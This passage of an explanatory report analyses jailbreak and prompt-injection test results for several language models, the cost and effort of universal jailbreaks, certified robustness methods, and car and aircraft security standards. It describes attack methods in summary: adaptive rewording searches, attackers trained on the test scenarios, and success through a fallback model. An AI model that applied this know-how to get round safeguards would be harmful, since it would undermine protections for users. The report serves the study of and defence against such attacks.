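The gap between the first and last rows is smaller than it looks because the rows count attempts differently. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each as an attempt, whereas an adaptive attempt was a whole search of up to three rounds. The disguises worked 17 times against Fable 5, so they succeeded on at most 17 requests, or 0.22%. Counted by request, the search was at least 23 times as successful as the disguises, while going by the percentages in the table, it appears more than a hundred times as successful. Against Opus 4.8, the search was at least eight times as successful by request.

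Learning from refusals can't explain all of that gap. More than half of the apparent successes against Fable 5 came in the first round of the search, and against Fable 5.1 a single rewording with no feedback did almost as well as the search. The fixed disguises may have failed largely because they were old enough for Anthropic's engineers to have read about them, whereas the engineers couldn't have seen a text that another model had just written for a particular request.

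Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, though part of the difference may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with it. But the rewording worked 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while the search worked less than twice as often. A better attacker alone would probably have raised both rates by more similar amounts.

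Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is largely explained by how often it gave no reply. It did not reply to 44% of the attempts in the last two rows, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the searches that drew a reply, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Giving no reply is a good response to a harmful request, but it is a problem for people with harmless ones. The study did not include such people, but IT Brief reports that Fable 5's wider "safety margin" can block prompts that might be benign.

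All these rates are probably too low for the models as Franco tested them, because the judges saw only the replies that a first automated check had flagged. The rates may still be too high for the finished products, whose makers add monitoring and more filters.

### Learning or just trying again

Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI agents against attacking language models in 21 scenarios for their benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The attacker could see the agent's earlier responses and change its approach, while the agent started each round fresh. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Adaptation may not account for all of this increase, because an attacker with 15 rounds has an advantage over one with a single round even if it learns nothing.

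Repetition alone could account for much of this rise. If every round had the same independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. With a first-round rate of 0.5%, it would be 7%. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that single-round tests understate the danger, but weaker evidence that adaptation is the reason. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the adaptive attacker with one that also had 15 tries but couldn't see the responses.

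A model's average result on the benchmark is also a poor guide to its risk in a particular use. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The small number of runs makes these two rates uncertain, but their ranges, 36–80% and 1–30%, don't overlap. The models' rankings varied so much between scenarios that a company choosing the model with the better average might get the worse one for its own task.

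The pooled results of three attacking models also contained up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. A developer who tests with only one automated attacker, however persistent, will miss some attacks that another would find.

### Two hundred attempts at Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for prompt injection with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. The results are in the model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model. Shade never succeeded while Opus 4.6 was writing code, even with 200 attempts at each goal. But when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, by clicking and typing, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the figures were 9.7% and 57.1%.

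If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. After 200 tries, the chance of having failed every time would be about one in 10¹⁷. The attacker succeeded less often than this because its goals were not equally difficult. Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 cases, and 11 successes out of 14 would give 78.6%.

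Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt at goal i succeeds. If attempts at the same goal are independent, the two published figures are

one attempt: the average of pᵢ = 17.8%

200 attempts: the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)²⁰⁰ = 78.6%.

Both equations hold if three goals are practically out of reach and, on average, about 23% of attempts on the other 11 succeed. The formula overstated the danger because more attempts did not help the attacker reach those three goals.

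Those three goals may still be achievable. By the rule of three, 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt, and a different attacker might do better. Fourteen goals are also too few to give a precise percentage. If they were a random sample of what attackers want, the true share achievable within 200 attempts could be from about half to just over 90%.

The system card also shows how much a score of 0% depends on the attacker. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 0% on an earlier version of the graphical test, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger attacker. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% against the old attacker, but 78.6% against the new one.

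Anthropic notes that this test gave a strong attacker a simplified scenario in which the model could always find the malicious text, and it expects lower rates in real use. That is plausible, but the 0% rate in the coding test could also differ in real use, because it came from one attacker and one set of tasks.

### A stronger attacker in September

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that by September 2026, resistance to attacks had become weaker in coding than in the graphical interface. The table compares the two models, both with extended thinking. The attackers changed between the two cards, so the table shows how much the results can vary, not just how much the models improved.

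| Model and task | Single attempts that succeeded | Goals achieved within 200 attempts | Single attempts, with extra safeguards | Goals achieved, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
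| Fable 5.1, graphical interface | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The extra safeguards for Fable 5.1 are probes that inspect incoming text for injected instructions. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the success rate of single attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore help a user a great deal against an attacker with one attempt, but hardly at all against one with 200. If a developer published only the single-attempt rates, readers would learn how well the probes work against a much weaker attacker.

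Most of the vulnerability to prompt injection in coding apparently came from another safeguard, one meant to prevent misuse. Fable 5.1 has classifiers, separate programs that look for requests involving hacking or biological weapons. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. About 64% of the requests in the stronger coding test went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack.

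Because the classifier did not flag those 2,826 requests, they may have contained the less dangerous attacks, so they do not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others. A user who loses files is harmed regardless of which model answered.

This weakness did not show up on a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan had collected from public competitions, choosing ones that worked against several models. The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, the best score for any Claude model. Opus 4.8 standing in for Fable 5.1 looked as safe on this benchmark as Fable 5.1 itself, with one success in 1,653 runs compared with four in 5,471, and the difference appeared only against an attacker that had trained on the coding scenarios.

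Earlier good scores had the same limitation. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The stronger coding attacker then succeeded against Fable 5 in all 40 scenarios. It also succeeded in all 40 against Opus 5, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported no successful attacks on that model in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the browser result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, and it provides no bound for coding.

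Anthropic considers the stronger coding test a "highly permissive threat model". The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, though against earlier Claude models, and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their victim has set up the agent, and repeated failures may give them away. For these reasons, 38 out of 40 shouldn't be read as a forecast. But anyone can open an account and practise privately on a public model, so that the victim sees only the attempt that works. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target.

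The September figures also date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on 9 November, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Neither the good graphical score nor the bad coding one can be assumed to hold for Fable 5.2, since both depended on how the model and its classifiers worked together. Franco's results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 show that a newer version can be easier to jailbreak.

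### Expert hours

If nearly every model can eventually be broken, the effort an attack takes may be more informative than whether one succeeds. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons and other biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

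The experts broke the first system with a publicly known flaw, but had to invent a new attack for the second. This is progress, because the second developer had fixed the known flaws. It also means that the times taken to break the two systems measure different kinds of work.

The exact factor of 40 deserves little weight. If experts found jailbreaks at random, with the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally robust systems, each tested once, would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. AISI has better evidence for the general trend than this single pair. It found that some other recent systems also took many hours to jailbreak, while others could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

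AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. How much effort this took seemed to depend mainly on how much the developer had invested in defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. KataGo was also vulnerable, despite its superhuman strength at Go.

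The well-defended systems often had strong defenses only on some subjects. Developers had concentrated their efforts on biology, and AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other subjects. Models with public weights are even harder to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers.

### Dollars

An attacker's budget is easier to compare across models than an expert's time. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

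Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 is like a machine's record of running for a certain number of hours without failure. It puts a limit on how easily an attacker could find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, which automatically combine known building blocks, but not by other means. FAR.AI tested a representative selection of attacks and held some back. For some models, an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

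This also explains how FAR.AI could find two unbroken models when AISI had broken every system it tried. AISI's experts could invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. The two also tested different systems, since AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. If we assume a reasonable rate of $200 an hour for an expert, AISI's seven hours would cost about $1,400. A model that costs more than $14,000 to break with an automatic toolkit might therefore cost much less for an expert to break, unless defences have improved since AISI's tests.

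There is some evidence that they have. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. That time is about ten times what AISI needed for its harder system, although the teams differed and the subject was hacking instead of biology.

FAR.AI argues that the weakest available model determines how safe the public is, because someone who wants help with a weapon can go to the model that costs $58. This argument is convincing for jailbreaks if the weaker model is capable enough to be useful. It doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the attacker has to target whichever model the victim has chosen, so a company can protect its own users by choosing a robust agent.

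### What counts as a success

It is usually clear whether a prompt injection attack has worked, because a program can check whether the agent deleted the file or sent the money. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because they produce text, and people disagree about whether a particular text is harmful. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not written some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources that would not meaningfully help anyone who wanted to do harm. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

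Both sides could be partly right. A safeguard can fail without making anyone more dangerous if the model's forbidden reply contains only information that a search engine would find. Anthropic's point about authorship is weaker if an older model standing in for Fable 5 wrote the text, because Anthropic's own prompt-injection tests count such replies against Fable. It isn't known whether that happened here. Outsiders can't check the review of user conversations, and Anthropic has an interest in its result.

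Automated judges can disagree widely about which replies are harmful. In Franco's study, the share of flagged replies rated harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5% across the five judges. The success rate against Fable 5 for the rewording and the search together is 4.45% if one judge's vote is enough, 2.72% if four must agree, and 0.82% if all five must. The study also included requests for insults and copyright infringement, so even if the 2.72% figure were perfectly accurate, it would not be the chance of getting help with a weapon.

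The opposite error is also possible, because some replies in the study began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A judge who read only the opening would have counted them as safe. AISI warns that its measure, how readily a model complies, doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

The number of breaks found in Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 depends on what qualifies as a break. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's policy allowed one of them, six produced no working attack, and four produced one only with the help of a second, less capable model. The total is 11 as first reported, four if any working attack counts, and zero if Fable 5.1 must produce the attack alone. Anthropic favours the count of zero because it expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. Someone defending a computer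 network might prefer the count of four, since real attackers can use two models.

After the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks and invited criticism. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes into account how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in the most severe category.

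Such a scale would have made the June dispute easier to follow, because the researcher and the company could have agreed that a safeguard had failed and argued only about how much it mattered. The scores could change, however. A jailbreak that one specialist has found and kept private scores low for ease of discovery, but that score would rise if somebody posted it online.

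## Mathematical robustness certificates for neural networks

The attackers who broke most of the twelve language-model defences did it by finding inputs that the designers had not tested. A robustness certificate is meant to leave them nothing to find within a stated limit. It is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, if the change is smaller than a certain size, will alter a neural network's answer. (Regulators' certification of aircraft and cars is something else.)

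Most certificates so far are for image classifiers. Testing can't establish what these certificates prove, because an image can be changed in too many ways to test them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Even if each number can only stay the same or move up or down by one step, the image has 3^150,528 variants.

### How randomized smoothing works

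To state a certificate, one needs a measure of size. Let the colour values run from 0 to 1, in 255 steps, and let δ be the list of changes to them. The usual measure is

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

where d is the number of values. A change of size 1 could take one value from 0 to 1, or move 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The certified radius is the size below which the proof covers every possible change.

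Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to calculate such a radius for any classifier, however large. Their method adds random noise to the image many times, drawing the noise for each colour value from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every noisy copy, and the most common label becomes the final answer. If pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, the certified radius is

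R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 99% of draws fall below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The formula turns an average, which testers can measure, into a guarantee about the worst case. That is normally impossible, because an adversary who chooses the conditions can make a rare failure common. Here the attacker chooses the image, but the defender adds the noise afterwards. The attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds with nearby centres largely overlap. With two possible labels, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from a change of size ‖δ‖. Even for that classifier, the probability of the original label falls only from pA to

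Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius formula with pB = 1 − pA.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so the method estimates it from noisy copies of the input. In the original experiments, it used 100 copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to compute a lower limit for pA. If that limit was not above one half, the program abstained. The chance of stating too large a radius was at most 0.1%. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, pA could be slightly below 1. At this confidence level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.9, so the lower limit is 1 − 6.9/100,000 and the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

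The 0.1% error allowance applies to each certificate separately, so someone who requested 1,000 of them could have up to a 63% chance of receiving at least one false one. A defender can cut the allowance to one in a million, which lowers the largest possible radius only to about 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker may be able to make the program abstain without making it give a wrong answer.

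### A patch outside the guarantee

Suppose that σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

No change to the input smaller than 1.16, even one designed by an adversary, can alter the answer. After a change of size 1, for instance, at least 63% of noisy copies would still get the original label.

If someone alters a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, moving all three colours by 0.5, then 1,200 values change and the total change has size 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3. This is roughly 15 times the radius. At that strength, the guarantee would cover a change to one pixel but not to two. It would cover the whole patch only if each value moved by no more than about 8 of the 255 steps, which is much fainter than the stickers researchers put on road signs.

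The patch may still leave the answer unchanged. The radius is what can be proved from pA and pB alone, for the worst classifier that fits them, and a real network may be much more robust. In this example, the noise added to a 224-by-224 image typically has size 194, yet 99% of the noisy copies keep their label, because random noise of that size seldom points in a harmful direction. The certificate doesn't establish whether a deliberately chosen patch of size 17.3 does, so someone would have to test it.

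### Certified accuracy today

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a program labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. The hardest standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on it at radius 0.5.

Much of the later improvement came from removing the noise before classifying each copy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a publicly available image-generating model and reached 71% certified accuracy. *DensePure* (2022) cleaned each copy several times and took a vote. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, retrained the classifier on the cases where the cleaning went most wrong.

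Other methods limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times that amount. If a two-way classifier decides by the sign of a score f(x), its certified radius is |f(x)|/K. This needs no noise and has no 0.1% allowance for error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with one to two billion parameters.

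| Method, tested on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Repeated cleaning and a vote, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Cleaning with a retrained classifier, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | Not reported | 22.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the true value behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, and the table doesn't show which of the two cleaning methods is better. It does suggest slow progress since 2022. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise only matched or slightly exceeded the results of Carlini and colleagues.

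On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1. The Lipschitz networks do best at very small radii. At radius 0.14, they certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 but only 41.2% of ImageNet.

These radii are small. If every colour value in a 224-by-224 image moves by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, the change has size 1.52. The 74% certified at radius 0.5 therefore doesn't cover a change of that size. The same method certifies 56% at radius 1.5, which is still slightly too small to cover it.

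### Large models and text

Smoothing can handle large networks because it uses only their outputs, but it has to run the network many times for each input. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cut the time nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

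Exact verifiers, which try either to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample, struggle much more with size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists the problems that verifiers faced this year. The largest image classifier had 138 million parameters. But for vision transformers, a more modern design, the team that set the problem shrank the networks to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Those networks label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifiers had to handle changes of just one step per colour value.

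The competition's text problem used a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The verifier has to prove a property of the classifier alone, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

Chatbots are even harder to certify because they can reply with any text. Smoothing was designed for programs that choose from a fixed list of labels, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes. Running a large model 100,000 times for each question would also take far too much computation. Researchers have therefore certified narrower claims, usually about changes to a limited number of characters or words.

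SmoothLLM, the first method with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because real attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that a jailbreak with at least k changed characters fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from known attacks. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but it fails if an adaptive attacker finds a jailbreak that survives scrambling better than the known ones.

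Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a version of the language model Llama-3 against changes to a limited number of words or word fragments. They also report that the success rate of one class of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The 1.2% was measured in tests rather than proven, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the whole request.

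### False certificates

A randomized smoothing certificate can be wrong because the theorem behind it assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, gave an example in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although the classifier's answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. They also proved that a classifier could have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on a thousand CIFAR-10 images even though a change no larger than 1 would change its answer on every one of them. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an inspection on a known set of images. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, a corrected method gave nearly the same certificates with almost no extra computation, so rounding matters mainly when the network's supplier wants to cheat.

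In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found a related gap in exact verification. The verifiers analyse an ideal network, but the deployed network runs on hardware that may add numbers in a different order. Networks built to exploit this difference misled every verifier in the study.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes an honest mistake in AuditVotes, a published method that discards noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. If it discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest get the same label, the share among the survivors is 0.9, but only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label. AuditVotes put the share among survivors into the smoothing formula, which isn't valid for such a filter. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, this gave a certified accuracy of 60%, while a correct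 calculation for the same filtered classifier gave 32%. Smoothing without the filter certified 39%, so the filter actually lowered certified accuracy. Khilji and colleagues then searched near each of 128 images and confirmed that the label changed inside the stated radius for 12 of them.

All these faults concern validity, meaning whether the proof establishes its stated conclusion. Engineers can find and correct them, and the verification competition now includes problems with known answers to catch unsound programs.

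### True certificates about the wrong changes

A valid robustness proof may not cover the changes an attacker makes. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that a smoothed classifier mislabelled them and issued strong certificates for the wrong labels. The alterations looked slight to a person but were large by the distance measure the certificates use. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level of σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where the altered images had slightly larger radii than natural ones at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels.

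A certificate for an altered image can be true even if the image's label is wrong, because it proves only that every image within the radius gets the same label. The original image got a different label, so the attacker must have altered it by more than the radius. Certified accuracy hides this problem because researchers calculate it on test images whose correct labels they know. Those labels aren't available to a program in use, so its operator shouldn't treat a large radius as a sign that the answer is correct.

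### Ending the cycle of broken defences

Cohen and colleagues wanted to escape what they call the "cat-and-mouse game", in which researchers propose a defence, a stronger attack breaks it and somebody proposes another defence. A valid certificate ends that game within its threat model. Even an attacker who knows the whole network, has unlimited computing power and invents a new method can't change the answer with an alteration that stays inside the radius. The Go program that trained against nine successive attackers had no such guarantee against the next one.

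A certificate permanently rules out one class of attacks, those within its radius, so the defender can concentrate on others. Attackers will often make larger changes instead, and Ghiasi and colleagues show that larger changes to photographs needn't be conspicuous. The certificate's value depends on whether anything in the real world keeps the attacker inside the radius. Someone who can only disturb a sensor slightly may have to stay within it, but someone who can paste a sticker on a sign has no reason to.

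Certificates are more useful when a network has few inputs, because a proof can then cover whole ranges of realistic values instead of tiny changes to one example. The verification competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. When researchers first tried to prove ten safety properties of these networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Such a proof helps guard against design errors, but it assumes the five inputs are correct. A similar proof for the system that issued the alerts over Washington could have shown that its advice was right for an aircraft 370 metres away, but not that an aircraft was actually there.

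## How certification standards treat deliberate attack

Regulators and independent inspectors certify a car, an aircraft or a factory controller when its maker shows that it meets the relevant standards. Engineers have mostly written separate standards for accidents and for attacks, so a maker can meet all of them and still overlook a hazard that each standards committee assumed another would cover.

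### Four documents for one car

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, deals with faults. Engineers work out what could happen if a part breaks or a programmer makes a mistake, and take more precautions where the result could be fatal. But a car can be dangerous without any fault, for example if a working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of weakness, which it calls a functional insufficiency, meaning that designers specified a function badly or that the function doesn't perform well enough. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who reads a phone because the car seems to steer itself. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it classes as feature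 abuse. The scope statement of its 2019 forerunner, which had the same title, also excluded feature abuse but did not mention cybersecurity threats. ISO has marked the current edition for revision.

Two separate documents cover security. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, describes how a manufacturer should look for and deal with threats to a car's electronics, from the first design until the last car is off the road. UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it. The European Union has enforced it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle and for its way of managing security, and it must renew the security management approval at least every three years. The United States does not apply the regulation.

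The subjects of these standards overlap. ISO 26262 accounts for this by requiring a manufacturer's safety and security teams to keep each other informed, but it leaves them to decide which team deals with a hazard that could fall to either.

### Who owns a sticker or a crowd

| Event | Most likely owner |
|---|---|
| A camera cable breaks | ISO 26262 |
| Glare hides a stop sign from the software | ISO 21448 |
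| Ordinary graffiti hides it | ISO 21448 |
| A sticker designed to fool the software hides it | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155, on a broad reading |
| Someone sends malicious commands through the car's modem | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
| A pedestrian steps out, knowing that the car will stop | ISO 21448, probably |
| A crowd deliberately traps the car | Unclear |

Graffiti and a hostile sticker can produce the same camera image. The 2019 document lists a function's "insufficient robustness" to variations in sensor input among the weaknesses that can make a fault-free car dangerous, which describes both cases well. Under the 2022 exclusions, though, the safety team is not responsible for the pattern if someone designed it to fool the car, so the division of work between teams depends on that person's intent.

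The security team may also consider a sticker on a road sign outside its scope, because nobody has broken into the car and the attacker need not have touched it. UN Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false satellite navigation messages and interference with sensors, but not altered road signs. A broad reading would include the signs, because the attack works through the camera. It makes sense for security engineers to judge what an attacker could do and for safety engineers to fix the weakness, since checking signs against a stored map would help with both graffiti and stickers.

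A crowd around a robotaxi is harder to classify. People who trap a car with cones exploit a function that is working as designed, so there is no fault, and they don't attack any electronic component. Safety engineers can treat bold pedestrians as part of normal traffic under ISO 21448. Deliberate trapping looks more like feature abuse, although the people doing it aren't using the car. A manufacturer could reasonably justify leaving these people out of each of the four analyses. To avoid this, it could start from the harm, such as a passenger trapped during an assault, and make one team responsible for it whatever the cause.

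### The security process for aircraft

Aviation has a single process for handling deliberate attack. The American standards body RTCA publishes it as DO-326A, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent ED-202A. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts the process as one way to satisfy the European rules and sets out the steps. The applicant describes the aircraft's security environment, lists the systems worth attacking and traces the paths by which someone could reach them. For each path, the applicant assesses how an attack would affect safety and how well the existing protections would resist it, then combines the severity with the difficulty of the attack to determine the risk. The applicant adds protection and repeats the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable.

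The applicant must also check that the protections work, using analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests. EASA adds testing "from the perspective of a potential adversary", but only when necessary. Experience with language models suggests such testing will often be necessary.

In the United States, the FAA has applied similar requirements since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787. It does this through special conditions, which are rules for a single design, and it issued 68 sets of them on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed turning them into a general rule for large airliners, engines and propellers, as EASA had done in 2020. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, but the delay matters less because the FAA applies the same requirements to each new design in the meantime.

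The FAA's proposed rule covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", which include malicious software and the effects of outside systems but not electromagnetic jamming. The FAA lists GPS data among the possible sources of vulnerability, so the rule could cover a false GPS signal but not jamming. Ordinary safety rules require designers to consider the loss of GPS. But a designer who assumes the loss comes from one aircraft's receiver failing will not consider what happens when every aircraft in the area loses GPS and they all call the same controller, as happened near Ruidoso.

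The two regulators also describe risk differently. EASA combines severity with the difficulty of an attack, whereas the FAA expects applicants to analyse "the likelihood of exploitation", which depends on motive as well as difficulty. An easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out would therefore count as high risk under EASA's approach but could count as low risk under the FAA's. The FAA rating would no longer hold if someone later had a reason to carry out the attack.

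### Which older aircraft it reaches

The security process starts when a company applies for approval, for example of a new aircraft, a modification or a new piece of equipment. An airliner that entered service before these requirements existed and hasn't been modified since doesn't have to go through it. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, listed outdated systems on older aircraft among the ways an attack could succeed.

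Modifying an old aircraft design can bring it under security review. In June 2026 the FAA published security conditions for the Boeing 757-200, an airliner that Boeing stopped building in 2004. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reports that Honeywell had revised the aircraft's electronics in a way that could allow more access from outside networks, and these new connections triggered the review.

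It is less clear how much of the old aircraft such a review should cover. While consulting on a new edition of its standard, EUROCAE (2024) noted the need for a minimum set of activities when a change brings security threats to a product that regulators first certified without security requirements. The new edition, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), known as ED-202B, appeared that October with a better treatment of changes. EASA's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* states that the agency's guidance still recognises the earlier edition, and announces further advice on applying the new one.

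A review of a single aircraft cannot fix some weaknesses, such as the TCAS flaw for which CISA had no remedy, because the transponders on all other aircraft would have to change too.

### Two audits of the FAA

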